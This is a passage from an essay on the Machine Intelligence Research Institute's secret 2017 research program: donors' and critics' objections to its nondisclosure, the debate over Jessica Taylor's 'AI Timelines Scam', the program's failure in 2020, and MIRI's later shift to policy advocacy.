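### A donor who stopped giving

A donor who writes under the name Larks made the opposite decision. Every December he reviewed the year's AI safety research and compared each organisation's output with its budget, much as a financial analyst compares companies. He had been a summer fellow at MIRI when it was still the Singularity Institute, had given it money for many years, and had friends on the staff.

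In his 2017 review, Larks noted that MIRI had put much of its best work on a research forum instead of in finished papers, and he warned that outsiders might find it increasingly hard to follow. He also gave MIRI no further credit for logical induction, which he had already counted in 2016, although Open Philanthropy had just based a large grant on it. Both choices are defensible, since Larks was judging what MIRI had done that year and Open Philanthropy was judging what MIRI's researchers were capable of.

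A year later he wrote that MIRI had published "essentially nothing" in 2018, apart from a few exceptions that he discussed. He had understood that the secret research would mostly add to MIRI's public programs, not that nearly everything would become private. He also knew that in 2010 the organisation had decided not to publish some work for similar reasons. As far as he knew, it had never released that work, and he wondered whether anyone there still remembered it.

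Larks accepted that some safety research might have to be secret, and he didn't want donors to push researchers into revealing dangerous ideas. But he said a group might also publish nothing because it had found nothing worth publishing, because its members enjoyed believing that they had exciting secrets, or because they were doing something wrong. He added the following year that intelligent staff were not much reassurance, because talented people have spent years in isolation on pointless work.

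He considered several ways round this:

- **Trusting the researchers' character.** This would work if donors knew that the researchers were exceptionally honest. Larks did not think he could say this of MIRI, or of many other organisations.
- **Letting major donors see the research.** They could then vouch for it to everyone else. If MIRI was doing this, Larks observed, it was keeping that secret from him too.
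- **Relying on employees.** They might expose wrongdoing without giving away dangerous ideas.

Taylor's account of how little she knew about MIRI's secret projects in 2017 suggests that employees may not have known enough to warn donors about problems, though it is only one person's testimony. Employees were also better placed to notice misconduct than a mistaken research direction that everyone around them believed in.

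Showing the work to a few outsiders was a more promising option. MIRI could have asked two or three respected researchers to read its private results in confidence each year and publish only whether they thought the work was going well. This would have taken some time and carried some risk of leaks. MIRI would also have needed reviewers who understood its aims but didn't already agree with them, and there weren't many.

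Larks decided not to donate to MIRI that year because he couldn't do so in good faith when it disclosed so little. He also mentioned its large budget and reserves. He donated instead to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at the University of California, Berkeley, and to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a small nonprofit. He wrote his conclusion in a simple letter-substitution cipher so that readers could form their own opinions first.

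He made the same decision in 2019. MIRI reported that year that its progress had been slower than expected, but he gave this little weight because he thought organisations' reports about themselves mostly reflect how optimistic they are. He also discussed two critiques of MIRI's work on decision theory by academic philosophers. He thought they were mostly wrong, but that they showed convincingly that MIRI's researchers misunderstood some of the academic work they were criticising. He suspected that secrecy had worsened MIRI's isolation from academia. MIRI asked him to mention that *The Journal of Philosophy*, a leading journal, had accepted one of its papers on the subject. The critiques and the acceptance both concerned research that MIRI had published, and outsiders could not have discovered such a misunderstanding in the private program.

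### Whether there had been much checking before

Some of Larks's readers thought he overstated the change. One argued that few people had checked MIRI's research even when it was open. Most academics and companies weren't interested, and the few outsiders who did engage with it, such as Paul Christiano, mainly said they didn't see why it would work. This reader had failed for years to understand MIRI's work until Garrabrant and Demski explained it better, so he was willing to wait a few years for another good explanation. But he had relied heavily on MIRI's yearly reports and its few clear results, and would have been unhappy to lose those too.

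This fairly describes how little attention MIRI got, but a few readers can be enough. Open Philanthropy changed its mind about MIRI's research because of one reader. The reader who was willing to wait recalled that Open Philanthropy had thought poorly of that research before logical induction, which was one reason he wanted MIRI to keep publishing at least a few clear results.

A researcher whose work MIRI funded objected that donors could judge an organisation by its public output alone, whether or not it also did private work. Donors don't reject a charity for spending money on management, she said, even though management produces nothing directly, and they could treat private research the same way.

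MIRI's public research sets a minimum on what donors get for their money. Suppose a gift to MIRI pays for public research worth 4 units, and the same gift to another group pays for research worth 10. MIRI is then the better choice only if the private research the gift also funds is worth more than 6 units on average. If success in that research would be worth 15 units and failure nothing, it needs more than a 40% chance of success. A donor who thinks the chance is 30% should give to the other group, and one who thinks it is 50% should give to MIRI. This comparison shows donors how much they are taking on trust, but they would need inside information to know which estimate is right.

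### Taylor's essay on timelines

Jessica Taylor, who had left MIRI about two years earlier, made a more serious accusation in her July 2019 essay "The AI Timelines Scam". The essay opens with an AI organisation that said AGI would probably arrive within twenty years, that many of its reasons were secret, and that revealing them would help others build AGI sooner. Taylor didn't name the organisation, but a reader guessed that she meant MIRI.

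Taylor argued that people are more willing to fund an AI project if they believe it can succeed soon, which gives its leaders a reason to promise early results. One of her examples was the Human Brain Project, whose founder, Henry Markram, said in 2009 that scientists could build a working simulation of a human brain within ten years. The European Union later backed the project with hundreds of millions of euros, but no such simulation existed by 2019. If the reasons for a prediction are also secret, critics have nothing specific to refute. In the discussion that followed, Taylor said that these pressures had broad effects, citing among other evidence a survey in which 73% of technology executives expected AGI within ten years.

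The example only partly matches MIRI. MIRI did keep its research private, partly to avoid speeding up AI, but it gave public reasons for its shorter timelines, and its appeals to donors relied little on dates.

### Bias, fraud and discretion

Scott Alexander, who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, objected to using words like "lie" and "scam" when people honestly report what they believe but their reasoning is unconsciously biased. Taylor replied that she didn't know how conscious Bernie Madoff was of lying to his investors, but that he had run a pyramid scheme either way. Madoff was a poor example, because he told a court in 2009 that he had known he was committing a crime. Another reader suggested a better one, Charles Ponzi, who started with a plausible way to profit from price differences and may have been in trouble before he discovered that transaction costs made it impractical.

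The distinction between honest bias and fraud matters a great deal to the people accused, but less to a donor deciding how much weight to give a forecast, because a sincere but biased forecaster can be just as wrong as a dishonest one. It also affects the choice of remedy, since outside review and published probabilities can correct honest bias, whereas fraud calls for an investigation. Taylor's argument did not show that MIRI's staff privately disbelieved what they published.

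Alexander also thought that someone could have written an equally compelling essay about bias towards long timelines. Another commenter linked, as examples, to statements by Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Rodney Brooks that AGI was far away. On this account, cautious predictions sounded more respectable because many researchers, especially those who remembered earlier AI winters, feared that the field would lose funding and credibility when excitement faded. Taylor agreed that there was pressure towards mainstream opinions, including medium-to-long timelines, and said people could consider it alongside the pressures she had described.

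These pressures don't simply cancel out, because they act on different people. A university professor may lose more by sounding excitable than by sounding relaxed, and the reverse may be true of a charity concerned with AI risk. One reader argued that nonprofits and academics have an even stronger motive than businesses to call a technology dangerous, because such warnings increase demand for their advice. This argument fits MIRI better than Taylor's point about promising early success, since MIRI was not promising to build AGI.

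A MIRI employee, stressing that he spoke only for himself, defended discretion. He argued that physicists who thought nuclear weapons were possible had good reason not to say so openly, and that someone who believes two existing technologies would combine to produce AGI might speed it up by explaining why. He also thought public debate on such subjects was one-sided. Suppose Alice stays silent about biological weapons to avoid giving terrorists ideas, and somebody else writes that such weapons are too difficult to worry about. Alice can't reply without explaining how to make them, so readers see only the reassuring side.

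The argument is sound for people who have dangerous knowledge, but outsiders can't tell them from people who only think they do. Another commenter gave the example of Alice, who can neither share what she knows nor explain why she can't, so everyone else has to decide whether to trust her.

One participant suggested a compromise. Forecasters could publish their probabilities, state what proportion of their reasoning was private, and explain the rest. This would reveal very little about how to build AGI, and other people could compare the forecasts with events. The MIRI employee thought that even strategies can reveal technical facts. The United States justified its Space Shuttle with implausible estimates of savings, and Soviet planners assumed that it must have a secret purpose and built a copy. This shows that outsiders draw conclusions from unexplained decisions, but the Shuttle had no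 secret purpose, so the Soviet planners might have done better with more information. A probability published alone also reveals much less than a spacecraft does. MIRI could have published its probabilities in April 2017 at little risk.

Incentives could have influenced MIRI's timelines without making them wrong. Taylor's case also depended on her judgement that the technical arguments for early AGI were unconvincing. She acknowledged that she would otherwise have written a very different essay, or none. AI has since advanced much faster than most people expected in 2019. Six years after the essay appeared, one of the commenters wrote that she had been far too pessimistic about AI's practical impact, and that the people promoting AI in 2019, whatever their motives, had been right that others underrated it.

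### What MIRI's main funder believed

In late 2025 Yudkowsky said that Open Philanthropy had believed AGI was further away and less dangerous than he did, and that these beliefs had controlled its funding. His claim bears on the charge about money. As evidence he cited a 2020 report by Open Philanthropy researcher Ajeya Cotra, which put the median date about thirty years away, and a report by Joe Carlsmith, which put the risk of catastrophe at about 5%. He also recalled Open Philanthropy staff telling him in person that MIRI should expect funding decisions to rest on roughly these views. He invited people who knew more to correct him.

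If he was right, MIRI's short timelines didn't help it with its most important funder, and a group that cared only about money would have sounded calmer. This counts against the simplest version of Taylor's argument, that organisations predict early AGI because donors reward them for it.

But several people with knowledge of Open Philanthropy disputed his account. One wrote that many of its staff had expected AGI in less than thirty years and thought the risk was above 10%. They had also put extra effort into short-timeline scenarios because they believed they could do more about them. A funder like that might well reward work aimed at early AGI even if its own best guess was a later date. Another commenter remembered a private talk in 2018 by two people close to Open Philanthropy, who took short timelines seriously but insisted on confidentiality. They feared that speaking openly would convince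 others that AI was important to get involved in, but not that it was dangerous. If this recollection is accurate, outsiders who wanted to compare MIRI's forecast with its funder's would have found both hard to examine.

Cotra's report came out as a draft in September 2020, after all of these grants, so it is only indirect evidence of what Open Philanthropy thought in 2017. If Open Philanthropy paid its 2017 grant in equal yearly parts, it provided about a fifth of what MIRI raised that year and a quarter of what MIRI raised in 2018. Many of MIRI's other donors were individuals who already worried about AI, and they may have found short timelines more persuasive than Open Philanthropy did.

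One reply to Yudkowsky included forecasts that would have been useful to outsiders at the time. In 2017, eight people at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute each drew a curve of their probabilities for AGI without seeing the others' answers. Their median dates were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079. Five of the eight therefore gave AGI at least an even chance by 2034, which is as early as anything MIRI's published wording implied. MIRI's forecast was not unusual among people who worked on AI risk, and they could reach a similar one without its private research. The agreement is weaker support than eight independent opinions would be, because the Oxford researchers talked to many of the same people as MIRI, had watched the same AlphaGo matches, and also depended on donors who cared about AI risk.

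## What became of the 2017 research program

MIRI's public accounts of its private research became more pessimistic between May 2019 and December 2020. In the first, its review of 2018, MIRI called progress "steady and significant" and in line with its high expectations, but much slower than it would have liked. It attributed the slow pace partly to the usual difficulties of developing software and was eager to hire more people to speed up the work.

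### Less confusion but few results

In December 2019 MIRI published a fuller assessment by Nate Soares. Progress that year had been slower than he expected, but he felt less confused each week than the week before. He and his colleagues would get stuck, stare at a problem for hours, and then realise that they had been thinking about it wrongly. He was disappointed that this had taken so much of the time, because he had expected more exciting results by then, but he still expected such results "reasonably soon".

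He described a typical advance as noticing that order theory was the right tool for three problems that had looked unrelated. Order theory is the branch of mathematics that studies rankings, including those in which some things can't be ranked against each other. To take an example that isn't from MIRI, the largest number that divides both 12 and 18 is 6, and the largest set contained in both {a, b, c} and {b, c, d} is {b, c}. In order theory these are the same operation, the greatest lower bound, so a mathematician can prove some facts about it once and use them for both numbers and sets.

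Finding such connections is progress in mathematics, but it doesn't show that the work is getting closer to aligned AI. Soares did not name the three problems. He also said, correctly, that years can pass between sizeable results in this kind of research, but this meant that a year without results could hardly count against the program. His sense of being on a productive track was a poor guide, since he had lost most of his hope in the project a year later.

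### What failed in December 2020

In a December 2020 MIRI update, Soares wrote that the private project he had been most excited about had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. The project was an attempt to find practical foundations for AI that people could align, without relying on gradient descent or similar machine learning methods.

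This was the most ambitious part of the program MIRI began in 2017. MIRI moved its main effort away from the whole program, though it gave no separate verdict on the other two themes, transparent parts of cognition and experiments on deeper alignment problems. Agent Foundations, its older mathematical research, continued. Soares and many others at MIRI still had some hope in the underlying theory and thought someone might rescue the projects, for example by finding mistakes in how MIRI had approached them. Soares didn't say that anyone had shown the idea to be impossible.

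The failure does not contradict Soares's report a year earlier that he was becoming less confused. MIRI had hoped that clearer thinking would lead to results on the main obstacles to alignment, but it had not led to them fast enough.

### Three possible causes

Soares did not know whether MIRI had carried out the project badly, the problem was too difficult, or the theory was wrong. The answer matters to anyone thinking of trying again, because a better team could succeed if the first one made avoidable mistakes but would waste its time if the theory was wrong.

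| Possible cause | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|
| Poor execution | Another team gets further with the same theory, or MIRI does so after changing how it works |
| A very difficult problem | Teams with other theories fail too, although MIRI's experiments mostly come out as its theory predicts |
| A flawed theory | Careful experiments contradict the theory, or someone proves that it can't work |

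A second attempt would help, but it might not settle the question. Suppose someone first considers the three causes equally likely, and then a new team tries the same theory. The new team has a 50% chance of failing if the first team executed poorly, 90% if the problem is very hard, and 100% if the theory is wrong. If the new team fails, the probabilities of the three causes become about 21%, 38% and 42%. Poor execution is now less likely, but the other two explanations are still almost equally likely.

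A third team with a different theory could help distinguish between them. If its chance of failing is 90% when the problem is very hard and 50% otherwise, its failure would change the probabilities to about 16%, 52% and 32%. All these numbers are invented, but they show why one project's failure is weak evidence about what caused it.

The software difficulties that MIRI mentioned in May 2019 are slight evidence of an execution problem. But the leading AI systems of 2026 are still neural networks trained by gradient descent, so nobody else has found a competitive replacement either. This suggests that the problem itself is hard, though the evidence is weak because few people have looked for a replacement that is also easy to align.

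Nondisclosure made the causes of the project's failure harder to tell apart. Other researchers could not repeat MIRI's experiments, check its theory for errors, or judge whether their own ideas were different enough to be worth trying. MIRI had expected to lose outside feedback when it adopted the nondisclosure policy, but the loss continued after the project failed.

### Timelines as a reason to stop

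Soares said he and Yudkowsky had lost hope partly because they were "moving too slowly", given how far off they thought AGI might be and how hard alignment seemed. He described the whole field as working under a deadline, which meant that researchers were better off abandoning work that was going too slowly for something with a real chance of affecting the first AGI systems.

MIRI had started this work partly because its 2017 forecast gave it a reason to hurry, and it now treated its forecast as a reason to give the work up. Both decisions are consistent with the same belief. But MIRI gave no new date or probability, and it didn't say whether its timelines had shortened since 2017. It could have kept the same forecast and learned only that the research was taking longer than planned.

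A hypothetical example shows that either change could lead to the same decision. Suppose MIRI's theory has a 10% chance of being right but needs 20 more years of work, and there is a 40% chance that AGI is at least 20 years away. Continuing then has a 4% chance of success. Suppose also that a search for a new plan has a 4% chance of finding one that works, that the plan would need 8 years, and that there is a 75% chance that AGI is at least 8 years away. Switching then has a 3% chance of success, so MIRI should continue.

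If shorter timelines reduce the old project's chance of having enough time from 40% to 20% and the new project's from 75% to 60%, continuing has a 2% chance of success and switching has a 2.4% chance, so MIRI should switch. It should also switch if its forecast stays the same but the old project turns out to need so many years that its chance of having enough time falls to 20%, because continuing would then have a 2% chance of success and switching would still have a 3% chance.

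The weak point in MIRI's case for stopping was that it had nothing better to switch to. It remained pessimistic about most alignment proposals it had seen from others, and said it was still searching for plans. Shorter timelines make a slow project less attractive, but they also leave less time to start a new one from nothing. MIRI had to believe it could find a considerably faster or more promising approach, and it offered no evidence that one existed.

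During the COVID-19 pandemic, many of MIRI's researchers lived and worked together in small groups in the countryside. MIRI thought this had shortened their feedback cycles and led to more changes of direction, the biggest of which was abandoning the 2017 program.

### Staff and money

Some of the people who had worked on the program left MIRI, some tried to rescue the program, and others moved to different experiments. MIRI, which had planned to keep growing, now considered hosting a wider range of projects, committing to one entirely new approach, or continuing some of the old ideas in another form.

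Two of MIRI's best-known technical recruits went to other organizations. Kmett, the Haskell developer, became head of software at Groq, which makes chips for running AI. He described his work there as making AI hardware more useful for the kinds of things he thought people could reason about. Buck Shlegeris went to Redwood Research, an AI safety group that does experimental work on existing machine learning systems. In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, Shlegeris recalled that by the time Redwood began that work in 2021, MIRI had "kind of given up on" the big project he had been part of.

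A shortage of money did not force the change. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grantmaker, had just awarded MIRI another $563,000 for future research. MIRI expected to spend slightly more than $7.4 million in 2020, up from its original estimate of $6.8 million, mainly because it had paid to relocate staff and take precautions during the pandemic. It forecast spending between $6 million and $7.5 million in 2021. Actual spending peaked at about $7.7 million in 2020, when the team was at its largest, and fell to about $5.4 million in 2022 after MIRI scaled back.

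### The public research that continued

MIRI warned that its published work did not represent its research as a whole, most of which was still private. The two public results it found most interesting in 2020 were both about how to model agents.

Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames offer a different way to say where an agent ends and its surroundings begin. In the usual model, a fixed agent sends actions to a fixed environment and receives observations from it. A Cartesian frame starts from a set of possible worlds W and a chosen division between agent and environment:

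A × E → W

A contains the agent's options, E contains the ways the environment could be, and each pair picks out one world. For example, a person can take an umbrella or leave it, and the weather can be wet or dry, giving four combinations. Treating the person's whole family as the agent would divide the same worlds differently. This makes it possible to ask how one agent can be part of another, which matters for an AI system made of several parts.

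The other result was infra-Bayesianism, by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel. It concerns a reasoner whose hypotheses may all be wrong, a problem Jessica Taylor had also faced in MIRI's machine learning agenda. A standard hypothesis about a coin might give it exactly a 50% chance of landing heads. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can give a range instead, such as 40% to 60% on each toss. The reasoner judges each action by its worst case within that range, which lets it make reasonable decisions without knowing exactly how the coin behaves. For example, it values a ticket that pays $1 on heads at 40 cents.

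Evan Hubinger also published a comparison of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI, mostly with existing kinds of machine learning. MIRI therefore still contributed to public alignment research, including work on systems its leaders doubted anyone could align.

### Whether MIRI released the private work

MIRI doesn't appear to have released any of the technical details it withheld in November 2018. In 2022 it tried to share more of its thinking, but this mostly produced essays about strategy and the difficulty of alignment.

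The case for secrecy weakened once the project had failed, because publishing failed ideas carries little risk of advancing AI capabilities. MIRI could have described one idea that didn't work, or explained which difficulties had taken the most time, and saved other researchers from repeating its mistakes.

MIRI had a possible reason to keep waiting to publish. Some of its researchers still believed in the theory, so they may have thought that more capable people could do something powerful with a few of the ideas. But if the theory was too promising to publish, it might also have deserved more researchers, and MIRI was reducing its work on it.

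### The turn to policy and communication

MIRI spent 2021 and 2022 looking for better plans, debating with others who worked on AI risk, and supporting its older research on a smaller scale. In 2023 it changed its priorities again, as its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, explained in a strategy update in early 2024. Its main goal was now an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans. Its second priority was communicating with the public in support of that goal. MIRI kept some technical research but expected it to have a lower priority.

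Bourgon gave two main reasons. MIRI had become less hopeful that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and the public and policymakers had taken warnings about AI more seriously than it expected. ChatGPT had made AI widely discussed, prominent researchers and company leaders had signed a statement about the risk of extinction, and a United States Senate forum had asked participants how likely they thought disaster was. MIRI still thought its policy work was very unlikely to succeed, but more likely to than any other plan it knew of.

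Timelines were again a reason for the decision, and this time MIRI published numbers. In autumn 2023 it polled most of its researchers on how long AGI would take to arrive. The median estimate was 9 years and the mean was 14.6 years. One researcher expected 52 years, but most gave a figure below ten. In April 2017 MIRI had put medium-to-high probability on no AGI by 2035, whereas at least half of those polled in 2023 expected it by about 2032. The team had changed in between, so the difference doesn't measure how far any one person's view had moved.

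In 2020 MIRI had asked which research could finish before AGI arrived. Under its new strategy, it wanted governments to delay AGI so that research would have more time. This reversed its position of November 2018, when Soares had left outreach largely to others. In a dissent published with the 2024 update, one MIRI staff member thought that research was still what MIRI did best over the medium and long term, and wanted more experimental work that could support regulation.

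### Judgments in 2025 and 2026

MIRI held its first fundraiser in six years at the end of 2025, and a reader asked which of its past projects had succeeded. Duncan Sabien, a MIRI employee giving his own opinion, called Agent Foundations a clear success. He thought a "research push of 2020/2021" had been "absolutely the right bet", although it had produced essentially nothing.

He may not have meant the 2017 program, since he didn't name the project and his dates overlap only with the program's last year as MIRI's main focus. He described an ambitious effort by many people to develop a speculative idea, which fits the 2017 program but could equally fit an attempt to rescue it or one of the experiments that followed.

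If he did mean the 2017 program, his judgment could still be right, because a program can be worth funding and still fail. MIRI spent about $17 million on all its activities from 2018 to 2020. If half of that went to the program, and the program had a 5% chance of success, it was worth the money as long as success was worth more than about $170 million. A real chance of preventing human extinction would be worth far more than that. But almost any research with a small chance of solving alignment would pass this test. A more demanding test is whether the same people and money could have achieved more elsewhere, and MIRI never published the probabilities needed to apply it.

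Sabien also thought MIRI's staff were fairly well calibrated about their projects' chances of success. Outsiders can't check this for the private work. The closest thing to a public forecast came in December 2019, when Soares expected exciting results before long, but he was wrong.

Redwood's own early research also disappointed Shlegeris and his colleague there, Ryan Greenblatt, and they drew different lessons from it. Greenblatt thought the safety field was trying too few different ambitious ideas. Shlegeris wished Redwood had started with a project that took about a month and produced a tangible result, so that its researchers could learn from their mistakes without losing much time. The two views are compatible, because a group can pursue a distant goal through short projects that show early whether its methods work. MIRI also wanted quick experiments, but it reported no result that would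 have let outsiders see whether the experiments were working.
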